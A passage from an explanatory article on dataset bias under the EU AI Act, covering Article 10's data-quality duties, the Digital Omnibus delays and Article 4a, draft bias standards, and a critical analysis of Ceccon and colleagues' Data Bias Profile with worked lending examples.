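|---|---|---|
| Use sufficiently representative data | Under-representation | A group that is small in the population too, and so has few members to test on |
| Keep errors to a minimum | Label noise and label bias | Accurate records of the wrong thing |
| Make the data as complete as possible | Missing records, and perhaps selective labels | Outcomes that nobody could have observed |
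| Set out assumptions about what the data measure | Poor stand-ins, such as cost for illness | Assumptions that are explicit but wrong |
| Allow for the place and setting of use | Train-test disparity | Changes after training |
| Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination | Any condition that could do so | Biases whose effects the provider fails to foresee |

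The duty to minimize errors also covers labels, because Recital 67 in the Act's preamble (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the quality criteria to data sets "including the labels". The examination for biases must also focus especially on cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", such as that of the bank that retrained its models on its own decisions.

Article 10 does not name prevalence disparity, class-conditional disparity, proxies, selective labels or adversarial evasion. (Article 15 requires protection against inputs designed to fool a model, but does not mention groups.) A dataset can therefore meet Article 10's quality criteria and still have several of these conditions. For example, if 2% of one group and 1% of another default on loans, a representative sample with perfect labels will contain the same difference. The provider must still consider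 whether that difference is likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but Article 10 gives no measure or limit for deciding this.

The requirement for representative data could also conflict with some corrections for bias. For example, the formula from Rolf and colleagues can give a small group more than its proportional share of the training data. A provider could argue that such data are "sufficiently" representative, since the article also calls for "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups concerned, but no court has ruled on this yet.

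These duties also cover test data. This is useful because label bias can go unnoticed when the test labels have the same bias, as Ceccon and colleagues point out.

### The law after the Digital Omnibus

Legislators amended the Act before Article 10 took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 27, 2026. It postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, as follows:

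| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Systems already on the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a 2027 scoring model without ever having to meet Article 10. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change significantly.

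Discrimination law applies in the meantime. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*).

The Omnibus also changes who may use sensitive data to look for bias. EU data protection law places special restrictions on information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not on age or sex. The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process this restricted data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus deletes that paragraph and moves the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.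 Article 4a does not require these additional organizations to look for bias.

To meet the conditions, the organization must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also limit access and re-use, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but legislators restored the tougher test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 4a already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for the 2027 and 2028 deadlines. The deletion rule may cause problems later, because a bias can return when a company retrains its model or the population changes.

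### Standards still in draft

Providers can look for the detail that Article 10 lacks in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. The first standard for the AI Act was cited on October 14, 2026, but it concerns quality management.

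Two other standards matter more for biased data, and both are still in development. The first, prEN 18283, is about managing bias and opened for public comment in October 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, describes its scope as covering both biased data and bias from the algorithm's design. The scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. That wording supports Napolitano's complaint that companies will keep considerable power to decide what counts as fair, although "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias.

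The second, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* says it defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which are almost exactly the criteria in Article 10. *Standardised bias?* notes that until these standards are ready, European documents on bias offer only technical recommendations.

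The standards bodies' procedures have also drawn criticism. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two organizations responsible, announced a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, so objections to the draft on bias might not affect its first edition. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

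### Three measures in one profile

Ceccon and colleagues proposed the Data Bias Profile in 2025 as a short numerical summary that developers could attach to a dataset, partly to help them comply with the AI Act. They call it a proof of concept. Developers can compute it using only the dataset's own features, recorded labels and group memberships. Below, group a is the advantaged group and group b is the disadvantaged one.

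The **difference in group shares** is P(G=a) − P(G=b). It is 0.6 for the bank's 10,000 applicants in the first section, 80% of whom were in group a. This measures how much the groups differ in size, so Ceccon and colleagues suggest judging it against the make-up of the target population.

The **separation difference** is meant to reveal label bias. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the recorded labels and examines how well it ranks people. Write A(i, j) for the chance that it scores a random positive from group i above a random negative from group j. A(a, a) and A(b, b) are the familiar AUCs within each group, while A(a, b) and A(b, a) compare people across groups. Then

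within-group difference = A(a, a) − A(b, b)

cross-group difference = A(a, b) − A(b, a)

and the separation difference is the average of the two. Ceccon and colleagues expected label bias against group b to make its members harder to classify and so raise this number.

The **strength of proxies** is the AUC for predicting the group from the features, as in earlier sections.

Rearranging the formula for the separation difference gives it a simpler meaning:

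½ × [A(a, a) + A(a, b)] − ½ × [A(b, a) + A(b, b)].

The first half is the chance that a positive from group a outranks a negative drawn equally often from either group, and the second half is the same chance for a positive from group b. If we set a threshold at each of those negatives' scores in turn, each chance equals that group's average true positive rate. The separation difference is therefore the equal opportunity gap averaged over these thresholds and measured on the recorded labels. It describes a model's performance at least as much as the data.

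### How the measures responded

To test the profile, Ceccon and colleagues removed or mislabelled records as in their earlier experiments, but this time they altered the test data in the same way as the training data, since both would have the same flaws in a developer's files. They stopped at 95% of the relevant records because the calculations fail at 100%. To strengthen the proxies, they added a column containing group membership plus random noise, and reduced the noise until the column was an exact copy of group membership.

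Each measure rose with the bias it was designed for and changed little with the other two. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely rose as the researchers flipped more labels. The separation difference and the proxy measure also varied widely between runs when most of group b was missing, so the profile is least reliable for groups with the least data.

Only the separation difference could realistically have failed. The other two successes were almost certain, because removing people from group b must increase the difference in group shares, and a classifier given a copy of G must become better at predicting G.

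### Adult and Folktables compared

Ceccon and colleagues then used the profile on two unaltered datasets: Adult, divided by marital status, and the Folktables employment data, divided by race. They published the separation differences as a chart without numbers. The rest of the table comes from their other results.

| | Adult: married (a), unmarried (b) | Folktables: white (a), not white (b) |
|---|---|---|
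| Difference in group shares | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Separation difference | High | Low |
| Strength of proxies (AUC) | 0.989 | 0.682 |
| Positive labels in group a | 44.5% | 56.9% |
| Positive labels in group b | 6.7% | 50.5% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The group shares would have been a poor guide to fairness. They are almost equal in Adult and very unequal in Folktables, yet the model is much less fair in Adult. The other two measures correctly indicate more unfairness in Adult, and Ceccon and colleagues predicted from them that weakening the proxies would help in Adult but not in Folktables. When they deleted the feature most closely correlated with the group from each dataset, unfairness fell sharply in Adult and hardly changed in Folktables.

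This supports using the proxy measure to choose a correction, though there are only two datasets and the chart has no accuracy figures. The match between the separation difference and the equal-opportunity gap is weaker evidence, because the separation difference is the equal-opportunity gap averaged over different thresholds. A developer could learn much the same by training a model and measuring its true positive rates.

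### What a high separation difference can mean

Ceccon and colleagues read Adult's high separation difference as "considerable label bias". An invented example shows why that reading is risky. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 people in each group, half of them creditworthy. 80% of the creditworthy people and 20% of the others have a good reference on file. The model ranks people by how likely they are to have a positive recorded label, and ties count as half. With correct labels the groups are identical, so the separation difference is 0. The table shows the effect of changing one thing about group b at a time.

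| Change in group b | Can the model identify the group? | Within-group difference | Cross-group difference | Separation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the creditworthy people have negative labels | Yes | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Half of the creditworthy people have negative labels | No | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Only 50% of creditworthy people have a good reference; labels correct | No | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
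| Only 10% of people are creditworthy; labels correct | Yes | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The third row shows a class-conditional disparity. Creditworthy people in group b are harder to recognize, so the separation difference rises to 0.15 even though every label is correct. If the uncreditworthy people were harder to recognize instead, because half of them had good references, the within-group and cross-group differences would cancel and the result would be 0. The fourth row shows a prevalence disparity. The model gives everyone in group b a lower score because fewer of them are creditworthy, which moves the group's creditworthy people down the ranking.

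The Adult dataset may be closest to the fourth row. Married people in it are more than six times as likely as unmarried people to have a high recorded income, and a model can predict who is married almost perfectly. The separation difference would therefore be high even if the census had recorded every income correctly. A developer who mistook this difference for label bias could spend money checking labels that were already correct.

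A low value can also mislead. In the second row, half of the creditworthy people in group b have the wrong label, yet the separation difference is 0. Those false negatives make group b's negatives harder to outrank, but they do so equally for positives from both groups, so the effect cancels out. This may partly explain why the measure hardly moved on COMPAS, where the proxies are weak. It can't fully explain it, because the proxies in Folktables are about as weak and the separation difference rose there.

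### Using the profile as evidence of compliance

Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the profile has no thresholds for separating mild bias from excessive bias, and they recommend it only for comparing datasets. A provider who reports a separation difference of 0.15 to a regulator has therefore not shown whether the data pass or fail. Ceccon and colleagues also concede that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data that reflect real differences between groups. The hospital with three possible histories faced the same difficulty.

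The profile does not cover selective labels or adaptation. A lender can calculate the separation difference only from the people it accepted, and the original profile stays the same when fraudsters change their behaviour after training. Ceccon and colleagues list shifts over time that differ between groups, and features that are biased or missing, as subjects for later versions. The profile also handles only two groups at a time, which is awkward for attributes with many categories.

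All three measures require data on each person's group membership. For age or sex, a provider can calculate them under the ordinary data protection rules. For race, it would normally need to rely on Article 4a and explain why synthetic or anonymized data were not enough. Since the calculations don't use names, pseudonymized records should suffice, which would make one of the safeguards easy to meet.

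Article 10 already obliges providers to consider some of the information the profile lacks, such as where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the labels are supposed to measure. Ceccon and colleagues also advise developers to compare several possible labels before choosing one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and chronic conditions. The lender could also have experts recheck a random sample of people in group b with negative labels. They would find one in three creditworthy in the first two rows of the invented example and none in the last two.
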